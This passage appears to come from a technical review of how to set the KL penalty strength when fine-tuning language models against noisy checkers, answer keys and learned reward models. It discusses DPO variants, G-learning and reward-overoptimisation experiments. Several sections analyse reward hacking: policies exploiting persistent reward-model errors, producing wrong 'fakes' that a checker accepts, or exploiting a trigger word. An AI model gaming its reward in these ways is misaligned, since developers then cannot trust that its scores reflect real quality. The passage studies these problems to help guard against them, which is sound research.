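The earlier limit on overestimation, σ√(2KL), came from setting β = σ/√(2KL). At a fixed KL divergence, this β is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, whereas the cost-based rule depends on their variance. They differ because the β in the bound is the one that gives the tightest limit on overestimation for a policy at a known distance from the reference. The policy may have been trained with a different β.

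If the designer wants the trained policy to end at a chosen KL divergence K, she needs

β = √((τ² + σ²)/(2K)).

This formula contains the variance of the scores, not just that of the errors. It is exact when scores are normal and approximate for other distributions when K is small. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) use the same formula in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. The next table compares the three rules, with τ = 1, K = 2 and β₀ = 0.5:

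| σ | β for the tightest bound at K = 2 | β that leads to K = 2 | Best β when KL has a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.12 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.06 | 8.5 |

The first two rules hold the policy's distance from the reference fixed as noise grows. Under the third, the KL divergence is λτ²/(2β₀²), which falls as noise grows, so the policy stays closer to the reference. Substituting this value for K in the formula for a chosen distance gives β₀/λ again, so the last two rules agree if the designer reduces the distance in this way.

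The bound alone is not a reason to choose a large β. In this model, the tilted policy's guaranteed true reward, J − σ²/(2β), equals τ²/(2β), which is half its actual true reward. A designer who chose β to maximise this guarantee would push β toward zero, just as she would if she knew the true rewards.

Developers often set a target for the KL divergence and, as Kwa and colleagues note, may adjust β during training to stay near it. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) chooses the strength of the tilt separately for each starting point, so that the tilted distribution reaches a fixed KL divergence from the current policy. If a few attempts score far above the rest, the method weakens the tilt, which corresponds to a larger β and keeps those attempts from dominating the update. But the rule responds the same way whether scores vary widely because some attempts really are much better or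 because the measurements are poor.

A fixed distance also moves the policy just as far from the reference when the scores contain little information. At a divergence of K, the mean true reward is τ√λ · √(2K). With K = 2 and τ = 1, it falls from 2 without noise to 1.41 when σ = 1 and 0.89 when σ = 2. The proxy reward rises from 2 to 2.83 and 4.47 at the same noise levels, so noisier runs have better-looking training curves despite their lower true reward.

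The same Gaussian model may explain a pattern that Korbak and colleagues listed as a gap in the Bayesian account. They cite a finding that average reward is roughly linear in √KL throughout training on human feedback. In the model, the tilted policy's proxy reward and true reward are both exactly proportional to √KL, but the true reward has a smaller slope. The designer therefore can't tell how much of the gain is real from a straight line for the proxy reward.

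A rule for β also cannot control the direction in which the policy moves. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), raising β kept a small summarisation model closer to the reference policy, but a method that suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable reached a higher peak true reward at a moderate divergence.

### Fresh noise and imperfect checkers

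If the noise has a mean of zero and is redrawn at each scoring, it doesn't change the expected reward of any output. The objective is therefore the same as without noise, and so is the best β. The noise does make each training step less reliable, but averaging over more scores or taking smaller steps can compensate.

If the designer scores each output only k times and averages the results, the remaining noise has variance σ²/k and she can treat it as persistent. The rule then gives

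β = β₀(1 + σ²/(kτ²)).

When σ² = τ², β is 2β₀ after one scoring, 1.1β₀ after ten, and 1.01β₀ after a hundred. G-learning, the earlier method for countering overestimated action values, also relaxes its penalty as its estimates improve.

A binary checker that makes random mistakes has a different effect, because it can only underrate correct answers and overrate wrong ones. As noted earlier, wrongly accepted answers (at a rate FP) and wrongly rejected ones (at a rate FN) shrink the gap in expected reward from 1 to

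J = 1 − FP − FN.

Gupta and Joshi identify J as Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. The tilted policy multiplies the reference odds of a correct answer by exp(J/β). To get the policy that a perfect checker would give at penalty strength β₀, the designer has to lower the strength to Jβ₀.

Suppose the reference policy answers correctly 20% of the time and β is 0.5. With a perfect checker, the odds of a correct answer rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × e² = 1.85, so the best policy is correct 65% of the time. If J is 0.5, the odds rise only to 0.25 × e = 0.68, and accuracy is 40%. Lowering β to 0.25 restores the 65%. If J is zero, the checker gives no information and accuracy stays at 20%. If J is negative, training lowers accuracy at any positive β, and a smaller β lowers it further.

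Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied how a policy changes during training with such a checker. They found in theory that without a KL penalty, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends, as long as J is positive. With a penalty, noise does change the endpoint, and the share of wrong answers settles below the reference policy's share if J is positive and above it if J is negative. When the penalty is strong, the difference between the two shares is roughly proportional to J/β, which again suggests lowering β in proportion to J.

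The match with Jβ₀ is imperfect because Rad and colleagues study GRPO, a common training algorithm that divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of answers to the same prompt. Noise changes that standard deviation, and the size of the change depends on the policy's accuracy. If FP and FN are both 0.25, their formula implies that training will reach the same endpoint as with a clean checker if β is 0.42β₀ for an endpoint of 20% accuracy, 0.5β₀ for 50%, and 0.24β₀ for 95%. The rule Jβ₀ gives 0.5β₀ in all three cases.

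Permanent errors at the same rates require a larger β instead of a smaller one. Suppose the checker still makes mistakes on 25% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones, but now always gives the same mark to the same answer. Then 43% of passing answers and 8% of failing answers are correct, so the expected true reward is only 0.35 higher for a pass than for a fail, and the best β is β₀/0.35, or about 2.8β₀. With β₀ = 0.5, the best β is 1.4 for permanent errors, whereas recovering the clean policy under fresh errors requires a β of 0.25. Permanent errors also limit accuracy to 43%, however small β is, because the checker gives the same mark to all passing answers, whether or not they are correct.

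Which rule applies depends on what the policy can learn. Gupta and Joshi observe that training can teach it to provoke or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones. An error that depends on the exact wording of a long answer may be permanent, but it behaves much like fresh noise in training because the policy will rarely write that answer again. An error with a recognisable trigger, such as the word "python" in the earlier example, behaves like a persistent one. A single average J can hide such an error, because a checker that accepts only 1% of wrong answers overall may still accept every answer that contains the trigger.

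### The learning rate in generalised Bayesian inference

Statisticians face a similar choice with the Gibbs posterior, mentioned earlier, which needs no trustworthy likelihood. In 2016, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker proposed updating beliefs this way with a loss function, which measures how badly a hypothesis θ fits the data:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · exp(−ω · loss(θ)),

where ω is the learning rate. It corresponds to 1/β in the tilted policy, with the reward as a negative loss. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) notes that ordinary Bayesian inference is the special case in which the loss is the negative log-likelihood and ω is 1.

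In this setting, the learning rate can produce shrinkage exactly. Take an option with true value μ, a normal prior with mean m and variance τ², and a noisy estimate V. With the loss (V − μ)²/2, the posterior mean is

m + [ωτ²/(1 + ωτ²)] · (V − m).

If ω = 1/σ², the factor in brackets is λ. The right learning rate is the inverse of the noise variance, so 1/ω, the counterpart of β, should grow in proportion to that variance. *Generalized Bayesian Inference for Dynamic Random Dot Product Graphs* (2025) treats the learning rate in a model of networks as the inverse noise variance of an approximate normal likelihood and infers it from the data along with the other unknowns.

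This matches shrinkage because the hypotheses are possible values of μ and the loss measures how far each one is from a noisy observation. In the tilted policy, the hypotheses are outputs and the score directly measures how desirable each one is. Changing β rescales all the scores but doesn't move any of them toward a prior mean.

A poorly chosen learning rate can be harmful even with plenty of data. In 2017, Grünwald and van Ommen showed that ordinary Bayesian inference can favour needlessly complex models in a simple regression problem. They used models with equal noise everywhere, but the noise in the data varied. A smaller learning rate fixed the problem, and their SafeBayesian method chooses the rate by testing how well the posterior predicts each new data point.

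Several other methods match the posterior's uncertainty to the actual error. For example, suppose an analyst estimates a mean from 100 observations with variance 4, using half the squared error as the loss. With a nearly flat prior and ω = 1, the posterior standard deviation is 0.1, but the standard error of the sample mean is 0.2. As a result, a 95% posterior interval contains the true mean only 67% of the time. Setting ω to 1/4 raises the posterior standard deviation to 0.2, which matches the standard error.

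When the noise variance is unknown, resampling the data can show how much the estimate varies. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) describes two established methods. Lyddon and colleagues choose ω so that the information in the Gibbs posterior matches that in a posterior built by resampling, while Syring and Martin adjust ω until the Gibbs posterior's intervals have the right coverage. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) reduces the computation by calculating how the posterior mean responds to small changes in each observation's weight. It calls choosing ω an "inferential calibration problem", not just computational tuning. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) treats ω as an unknown with its own posterior.

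These methods need data that show how large the noise is, which a reward model's fixed scores don't provide. Retraining the reward model on resampled human judgements would help, but like an ensemble it would miss any bias the models share. A set of careful evaluations, like the one used to estimate λ above, could reveal that bias. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* reports that very few methods exist for choosing a learning rate before there are any data, and a developer who has not yet evaluated any outputs has much the same problem in choosing a penalty strength.

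The designer also wants good outputs, whereas statisticians usually want intervals that contain the true value as often as claimed. Even a perfectly calibrated model of her uncertainty wouldn't give her β₀, which she also needs to calculate β.

### Adjusting β to the preference data

Some methods for training language models adjust β to the quality of the data. Most of them build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the tilted policy to express the reward in terms of the policy, as β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a constant, and fits this reward to the raters' choices. If training raises the log odds of the preferred answer over the other by h, the predicted probability that raters prefer that answer is 1/(1 + exp(−βh)).

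Random labelling errors affect DPO much as they affect a binary checker. Suppose 90% of raters prefer one answer, but 20% of the labels are flipped. The recorded share drops to 74%, and the best value of βh falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Multiplying β by 0.48 would restore the original h. For a true share of 60%, the factor would be 0.59, so no single β restores h for every pair. In their paper on robust alignment, Wu and colleagues found that when 40% of labels were flipped, lowering β did not bring performance back to the level reached with clean labels. A smaller β also magnifies the effect of chance errors in the recorded shares.

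They found a clearer benefit from a smaller β when the reference policy was poor. As they raised the share of bad text in the reference policy's training data, leaving the preference data unchanged, the best β fell. They also call this noise, but a poor reference policy is a reason to weaken the penalty, while persistent reward errors are a reason to strengthen it.

The same group set β from the preference pairs themselves in *β-DPO* (2024). They compared ordinary pairs of similar quality with pairs that set a preferred answer against one from a weaker model. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 on the similar pairs cut the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers from 42% to 33%. On the pairs with a large gap, a larger β helped. Their method therefore multiplies a baseline β by

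1 + a(M − M₀),

where M is the average reward gap in the current batch, M₀ is a running average of such gaps, and a is a number between 0 and 1.

The full method, which also filters out pairs with unusual gaps, raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 51.5% to 57.1%. Filtering alone raised it to 53.4%. Choosing β for each pair was less reliable than choosing it for each batch. When 40% of the pairs had a large gap, the win rate was 29% with standard DPO, 35% with the batch method and 17% with the pair-by-pair method. Wu and colleagues explain that separate values magnify the effect of outliers.

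This rule adjusts β in the opposite direction from a correction for noise. In the usual model of preferences, raters choose the worse answer 45% of the time when the reward gap is 0.2, but 5% when it is 3. Labels are therefore least reliable for close pairs, which is where the rule lowers β. Wu and colleagues themselves found that removing the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps improved performance, and they suggest that these pairs are especially likely to have flipped labels. The rule raises β for obvious pairs to stop the policy from becoming overconfident about them.

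Later methods again adjusted β for each pair. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) estimate how the policy would rank a pair if β were slightly higher or lower. They then move β for that pair in whichever direction would separate the two answers more clearly. Their method outperformed β-DPO on general chatbot tests, but it can't detect mistaken preferences because it checks only whether changing β strengthens the recorded preference.

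*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) trains a reward model to estimate the reward gap in each pair, then strengthens the training signal for close pairs, as a smaller β would, and weakens it for obvious ones. On a summarisation task, the method beat β-DPO by about 5% at standard sampling settings and by 11.3% when sampling was more random. Rho notes that β-DPO can produce a negative β for difficult batches, and warns that strengthening the signal for close pairs risks fitting their noise.

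*MixDPO* (2026) gives β a probability distribution because people differ in how strongly they prefer one answer to another. If half the raters firmly prefer one answer and half firmly prefer the other, the recorded share is 50% for each, the same as if nobody cared. A designer who treated the disagreement in the first case as noise would suppress real information about what people want.

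## What do experiments with a known amount of noise show?

The rules for setting β depend on how noisy the rewards are, which a designer can rarely measure. An experimenter who adds the noise herself knows how much there is, so she can check whether noisier rewards call for a stronger penalty. The most direct precedent is the G-learning algorithm mentioned earlier. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) introduced it as a way to use a KL penalty to counter the optimizer's curse, which the paper calls the winner's curse.

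### The curse in Q-learning

G-learning modifies Q-learning, a standard algorithm for agents that act over many steps. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards. After each step it moves this estimate toward

reward received + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the actions available there, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards.

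The maximum estimated value is subject to the optimizer's curse, so it is too high on average unless the agent can already identify the best action with certainty. This error enters the estimate for the previous situation and spreads backwards from there. A bad action can look good because it leads to situations whose values are all too high. Correcting the forecast doesn't change the decision in a single choice, but in Q-learning the forecast for one situation affects the choice made in the situation before it.

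G-learning replaces the maximum with a softer quantity. Fox and colleagues work with costs and write β for the inverse of the penalty strength; converted to rewards and to the usual β, the quantity is

β ln Σ π_ref(a′) · exp(Q(s′, a′)/β).

The highest value of the penalised objective is β ln Z. It approaches the maximum action value as β approaches zero, and the average action value under the reference policy as β grows. In the experiments, the reference policy chooses all actions with equal probability.

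Their argument that some β removes the bias assumes that the current estimates are unbiased. The ideal target would use the estimate for the action that is truly best. On average, the mean estimate under the reference policy is at or below that target, and the maximum estimate is at or above it. The formula moves continuously from one to the other as β changes, so some β in between must give the right target on average.

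For example, suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and each estimate has unit noise. The higher estimate averages 1.20, and the plain average of the two is 0.50. With β = 0.35, the formula gives 1 on average, which is the true value of the better action. Four times as much data would halve the noise, and the β that removes the bias would then be about 0.037. If both actions were worth the same, no finite β would remove it. The right β therefore depends on the gap between the true values, which is what the agent is trying to learn.

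Fox and colleagues therefore treat the argument as a proof that a suitable β exists, and imagine an oracle that supplies it, perhaps with a different β for each situation. They also call their approach frequentist and contrast it with Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a posterior distribution over the values. So they don't present their method, the closest precedent for using a KL penalty against the curse, as Bayesian shrinkage.

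### A penalty that fades

Instead of using the oracle, Fox and colleagues set the penalty strength to 1/(kt), where t is the number of updates and k is a constant. The penalty is strong while the estimates are based on little data and weakens as data accumulate. They chose k for each environment by making five preliminary runs and keeping the value with the lowest cost. They also tried making the penalty proportional to a running average of the prediction error and got similar results.

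Their main test was an 8 × 8 grid in which an agent walks to a goal and sometimes slides onto a neighbouring square. Each step had an average cost of 1 in the first two versions. In the third, the average cost varied between 1 and 3 depending on the square and the move. The chosen values of k imply these penalty strengths:

| Standard deviation of the cost of a step | Chosen k | β after 10,000 updates | β after 250,000 updates |
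|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.00005 | 2 | 0.08 |

The noisier versions did best with a stronger penalty at every stage. However, five trial values are too few to show whether β should grow with the noise's variance or its standard deviation. The third version also differed from the others in more than its noise.

In a fourth environment, an agent walked along a cliff with no randomness in its moves or rewards, yet k was 0.000001, which makes the penalty 50 times as strong as in the noisiest grid. The penalty helped there because the agent took a random action 10% of the time, and near the edge a random action could make it fall. Staying safe at the edge means ruling out one move entirely, which requires a large KL divergence from the reference policy, so the penalised agent preferred paths further away. The best penalty therefore depended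 on how harmful random exploration was, as well as on noise in the rewards.

Across 100 runs of each grid, G-learning beat all five alternatives in both versions with noisy costs. Its value estimates had less bias and less absolute error, and its policies came closer to the optimum sooner. One alternative, which always used the plain average as if β were infinite, did better than Q-learning at first in every version but then fell behind. This supports starting with a strong penalty and weakening it.

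All this noise was redrawn each time the agent visited a square, so the errors in its estimates shrank as it gathered data, and the penalty could safely shrink with them. The errors of a fixed reward model remain however much data the agent gathers, so the same schedule would remove the penalty even though the rewards were no more accurate.

### A penalty toward the previous policy

Fox and colleagues contrast their penalty, which uses a fixed reference policy, with methods that penalise each new policy for differing from the previous one. In *Leverage the Average*, Vieillard and colleagues (2020) showed that the second kind of penalty implicitly averages the value estimates from successive rounds, so independent errors partly cancel instead of accumulating.

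The effect is easy to see for a single choice. In each round, the best penalised policy multiplies the previous policy by exp(rₜ(y)/β), where rₜ is that round's score. After T rounds the policy is proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(Σ rₜ(y)/β) = π₀(y) · exp(T · r̄(y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting policy and r̄ is the average score. This is the tilted policy for the averaged scores, with π₀ as the reference and a penalty strength of only β/T.

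Suppose A is better than B by 0.1, each comparison has noise with a standard deviation of 1, β is 10, and the starting policy is indifferent. If the reference is updated to the current policy after each round, the log odds of A after 1,000 rounds average 10 with a standard deviation of about 3, so the policy almost certainly favours A. A fixed reference with the same β would leave A's probability barely above 50%, even with perfectly averaged scores. The moving reference lets the policy go as far as the evidence supports, provided that the errors are independent. If A is no better than B but a persistent error adds 0.1 to its score, the policy with the moving reference shifts to A just as surely, while a fixed reference would keep it close to indifferent.

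### Checkers that make random mistakes

Rad and colleagues brought controlled noise to language models. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 Python problems. The program that ran the tests gave a verdict on each answer, and they flipped that verdict at random, independently for every attempt. They used GRPO with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty, trained for 1,410 steps, and repeated each setting five times. J is again 1 minus the rate of wrongly accepted answers and the rate of wrongly rejected ones. The model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems before training and these shares afterwards:

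| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model improved whenever J was positive, hardly changed when J was zero, and lost nearly all its ability when J was slightly negative. This fits the prediction that the sign of J determines the direction of learning.

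The experiment gives weaker support to the other prediction, that noise changes only the speed of learning. With J = 0.7 the model made 73% of the gain it made with a clean checker, and with J = 0.3 it made 40% or 23%. We would expect gains roughly proportional to J if noise only slowed learning, but also if it permanently limited what the model could learn. The curves were still rising when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where the runs would have ended.

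The two settings with J = 0.3 gave different results because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. Early on, when most answers are wrong, a checker that never rejects correct answers but accepts 70% of wrong ones produces widely varying rewards, so the division shrinks the useful signal. At an accuracy of 13%, the theory implies that learning should be 2.3 times as fast with the checker whose only errors are rejecting correct answers. Rad and colleagues instead explain the difference with their formulas for the last stage of training, but these predict faster progress with the checker that accepts wrong answers, which gave worse results here.

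The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much faster than the theory implies. At the starting accuracy, that model should have changed less than a third as fast as the slower of the two models with J = 0.3, but it lost 12.6 points while the other gained 1.8. Rad and colleagues suspect that a failing model writes longer answers, which hit the length limit and automatically score zero. If so, a systematic error caused the largest departure from the theory, which assumes random noise.

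Every run had β = 0, so their account of the KL penalty is theoretical. They model the penalty as a pull toward the reference policy, which is zero when both policies have the same log odds of a wrong answer and grows with the difference. The policy settles where this pull balances the push from the checker, so the sudden switch at J = 0 becomes a gradual change. When J is negative, any positive β preserves some correct answers, though a tiny β preserves very few.

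The formula for the tilted policy leaves out GRPO's rescaling, but it gives an idea of how much the penalty helps or hurts. With a reference accuracy of 12.8% and β = 0.1, the best policy would be correct 5% of the time at J = −0.1, compared with 0% without a penalty. At J = 0.3 it would be correct 75% of the time instead of 100%. If a developer knows that J is positive, the penalty only lowers accuracy. A developer who isn't sure may accept that loss as protection against a negative J. But she would do better to check a sample of verdicts and estimate J because, as Rad and colleagues stress, a penalty can't make a misleading checker useful.

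### Answer keys with mistakes

In mathematics training, the answer key to a problem may be wrong even when the program that compares answers works perfectly. This error lies between fresh and persistent noise because it recurs every time the model attempts that problem, but may be unrelated to errors in other problems.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish two cases. If the model never produces the wrong answer in the key, all its attempts score zero and the problem teaches it nothing. If it sometimes does produce that answer, training reinforces the mistake. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 problems with β = 0.001. For the first case they used keys that the model was unlikely to produce, and for the second they took wrong answers from the model's own attempts. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests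 was 24.8% before training and reached these levels afterwards:

| Problems with a wrong key | Model doesn't produce the wrong answer | Model produces the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Training still helped when 70% of the answer keys rewarded the model's own mistakes, but at 90% it left the model worse than before. Early in training, accuracy rose about as fast on the problems with wrong keys as on the others, but later it fell behind. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that what the model learns from correctly labelled problems carries over to the rest. Unrelated mistakes have no common pattern for the model to learn, whereas a checker that accepts every answer containing the word "python" rewards the same pattern on every problem. This may be why such a checker can ruin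 a model that would still improve despite many unrelated errors.

Yang and colleagues also derive a critical share of wrong keys, above which the wrong answers win:

ρ_c = γG_c/(γG_c + G_n).

G_c and G_n are the average strengths of the training signal from correctly and wrongly labelled problems, and γ measures how much learning carries over from the first group to the second. With a KL penalty, their formula becomes

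(γG_c − βΔ)/(γG_c + G_n), where Δ = ln[π_ref(correct answer)/π_ref(wrong answer)].

Surprisingly, this implies that if the reference policy favours the correct answer, so that Δ is positive, a stronger penalty would make training less tolerant of wrong keys.

The minus sign comes from treating the penalty as a constant push of size βΔ against the correct answer. In fact the penalty pulls the policy toward the reference policy's odds, as in Rad and colleagues' model. If the log odds of the correct answer are L, the pull is β(Δ − L), which is zero at the start of training and favours the correct answer once L falls below Δ. The policy then settles at

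L = Δ + [γ(1 − ρ)G_c − ρG_n]/β,

where ρ is the share of wrong keys. The correct answer remains the more likely one as long as ρ is below

(γG_c + βΔ)/(γG_c + G_n),

which is their formula with the sign reversed. With γ = 0.5, G_c = G_n = 1, Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the critical share rises from 33% to 40%, whereas their version lowers it to 27%. The penalty helps here because the reference policy already knows the right answer. If it favours the wrong one, Δ is negative and the penalty makes matters worse. The experiments can't settle the sign, since at β = 0.001 the two versions differ by about a tenth of a percentage point.

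Answer keys that the model never matches also strengthen the KL penalty indirectly, because problems with such keys provide no reward signal but the penalty still applies to them. If 90% of the keys are like this and the model's behaviour changes in the same way on all problems, the penalty weighs ten times as much relative to the reward as it would if all the keys were correct.

The closest thing to a test of a stronger KL penalty is a comparison by Yang and colleagues with 50% wrong answer keys. They added a confidence penalty, which discourages the model from putting nearly all its probability on one next token and so resembles a KL penalty toward a uniform policy. When the keys rewarded the model's own mistakes, the penalty raised the average score in mathematics from 35.5% to 36.6%, and on three tests in other subjects from 49.1% to 56.2%.

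The paper's own method corrects the answer key instead. If the model's most common answer to a problem stays the same and becomes more frequent over time, that answer replaces the one in the key. This raised the two averages to 41.9% and 53.9%. But the mathematics result was sensitive to tuning. Halving the threshold for how fast an answer's frequency must rise lowered it to 35.4%, no better than leaving the key alone. At its best setting, the method helped far more in mathematics than restraining the policy did, but slightly less in the other subjects.

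### When each action has only one score

Fresh noise averages out only if the training method averages the rewards themselves. Aouali and Sakhi (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, study an objective for which this isn't true. It learns from a record of past recommendations by raising the log-probability of each recorded action with a weight of exp(R/β), where R is the reward observed on that occasion. With unlimited data, the best policy is proportional to

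π_ref(a) · E[exp(R/β)],

where π_ref is the system that made the recommendations and the average runs over the noise in the reward. The ordinary penalised objective averages first and gives exp(E[R]/β).

The order matters because the exponential gives more weight to variable rewards, as it did to uncertain ones in the optimality reading of the penalty. Suppose one recommendation always earns 0.5 and another earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. If they were equally common in the past, the ordinary objective gives them equal probability. This objective makes the second 3.8 times as likely as the first at β = 0.25 and 74 times as likely at β = 0.1.

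With a noisy checker, the same objective limits how much the policy can learn. In the earlier example, the reference policy is right 20% of the time and the checker errs on 25% of both correct and wrong answers. Permanent errors limited accuracy to 43% there, while random errors set no limit. Under the weighted objective, random errors also limit accuracy to 43%, because the method uses each recorded mark unchanged and more records add correct and wrong answers in the same proportion.

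Aouali and Sakhi favour objectives of this family because they are easier to optimise. On three recommendation datasets with 60,000 to a million possible actions, these objectives produced better policies than direct estimates of the reward and were less sensitive to batch size and learning rate. A developer using the exponential version with noisy rewards could average several rewards for the same action before applying the exponential.

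### Why developers drop the penalty

Many developers who train models with automatic checks now leave out the KL penalty. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two openly published systems from 2025, were early examples. DAPO's developers argued that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started, so keeping it close serves little purpose. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to run the reference policy during training.

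When only correctness matters, the earlier analysis of fresh noise supports leaving out the penalty, because random errors with a positive J give no reason to add one. Developers usually still keep clipping, a second restraint that limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent copy of itself. Like a penalty toward the previous policy, clipping steadies individual steps without determining where training ends. In Rad and colleagues' theory, clipping doesn't change the direction of learning when steps are small.

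In the sweep in *AGPO*, β = 0 gave the best single-attempt scores on all five mathematics tests, which supports the same conclusion. However, AGPO is unusual in that it puts most of its weight on suppressing wrong answers and little on reinforcing correct answers that are already common. *AGPO* notes that this makes the method less dependent on a KL penalty, so the result may not carry over to GRPO.

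Moving away from the reference policy can also reduce the number of problems a model solves over many attempts, which single-attempt scores don't measure. On a standard set of mathematics problems, GRPO raised the single-attempt score from 63.1% to 76.2%, but the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 96.7% to 94.7%. With AGPO, that share was 96.6%. A possible explanation, from Rad and colleagues' theory, is that without a penalty, the correct method that is most common at the start displaces the other correct ones. A developer who wants to keep that variety has a reason to use a positive β₀, in which case noise matters again.

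None of these language-model experiments varies β together with a persistent error that a policy can learn to exploit. Rad and colleagues used random errors without a penalty, Yang and colleagues used wrong keys with a single small β, and the AGPO sweep added no errors.

The tilted policy suggests what such an experiment might find. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time and produces a fake, a wrong answer that the checker accepts, once in 10,000 attempts. Both kinds of answer score 1, so the penalised optimum multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and correct answers remain 2,000 times as common as fakes at any positive β. Without a penalty, a policy that produces only fakes scores as well as one that produces only correct answers. Even a very small β could therefore keep fakes rare, if training ran long enough to reach the optimum. But if the reference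 policy solved the problem only once in 100,000 attempts and produced fakes at the same rate as before, fakes would be ten times as common as correct answers at any positive β.

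## Does the penalty protect language models trained on learned reward models?

A reward model trained on human judgments has persistent errors that a policy can learn to exploit, so it is a harder test for the penalty than a checker that makes random mistakes. The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which measured how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point, and whether a KL penalty makes a difference.

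### Gold and proxy reward models

Asking people to judge every policy would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model scored pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer was always labelled as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. This design makes overestimation measurable, but it doesn't measure any gap between the gold model's scores and what people want.

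They optimised the proxy reward with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one that scores highest. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000.

One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of ten answers, a small proxy reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Its top choice from a hundred was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy reward than "A sponge" (0.90 versus 0.23) but a lower gold reward (−0.34 versus 0.48).

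Single prompts are erratic, but the averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. The proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward rises and then falls. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold reward:

best-of-n: d · (a − c · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − c · ln d)

The constants a and c depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller c, so the gold reward reached a higher peak, at a larger KL divergence. The size of the policy mattered less, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula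 also fits DPO and similar methods.

Gao and colleagues also derived the shrinkage formula and noted that independent normal noise can slow the rise of the gold reward but can't make it fall. They therefore link the slower rise to noise and attribute the later fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

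### A penalty that works like early stopping

In one set of reinforcement-learning runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference, but the gold reward at any KL divergence was the same with or without a penalty. The penalty affected the gold reward in the way that stopping an unpenalised run early would.

The penalised runs had a higher proxy reward at the same divergence, which makes sense because the tilted policy has the highest expected proxy reward of any policy at its distance from the reference. But the gold reward did not measurably increase, so nearly all of the extra proxy reward was overestimation. If the errors had been independent normal noise, a share λ of the extra would have been real. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold rewards, the researchers left it out of all their other experiments.

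They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They mostly used default settings for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and tested the penalty with only one size of policy and reward model. PPO clips its updates, which indirectly slows the policy's drift from the starting point. This indirect effect seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

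This result fits poorly with interpreting the penalty as shrinkage. When some scores are noisier than others, shrinking each score separately leads to better outputs at the same KL divergence, which raises the whole curve. In this experiment, the penalty only selected a point on the curve. Selecting a point is still useful, because a policy that moves too far from the reference can lose all the gold reward it gained. In the best-of-n formula, the gold reward returns to its starting value when d reaches twice its value at the peak.

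### Finding the peak

The best-of-n formula can also be written as a · d − c · KL. This has the same form as the earlier objective, which subtracts β₀ from the true reward for each unit of KL divergence, with c in place of β₀. So moving away from the reference policy has a downside even for a designer with no other reason to stay near it, because the reward model becomes less accurate farther from that policy.

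This gives a rule for β. Suppose the tilted policy's gold reward follows this curve and its proxy reward is s · d. The penalised objective is then s · d − β · d², which peaks at d = s/(2β). The gold reward peaks at d = a/(2c). The two peaks coincide when β = cs/a. If a/s equals the shrinkage factor λ, as it would if noise alone explained the difference in slope, the rule becomes

β = c/λ.

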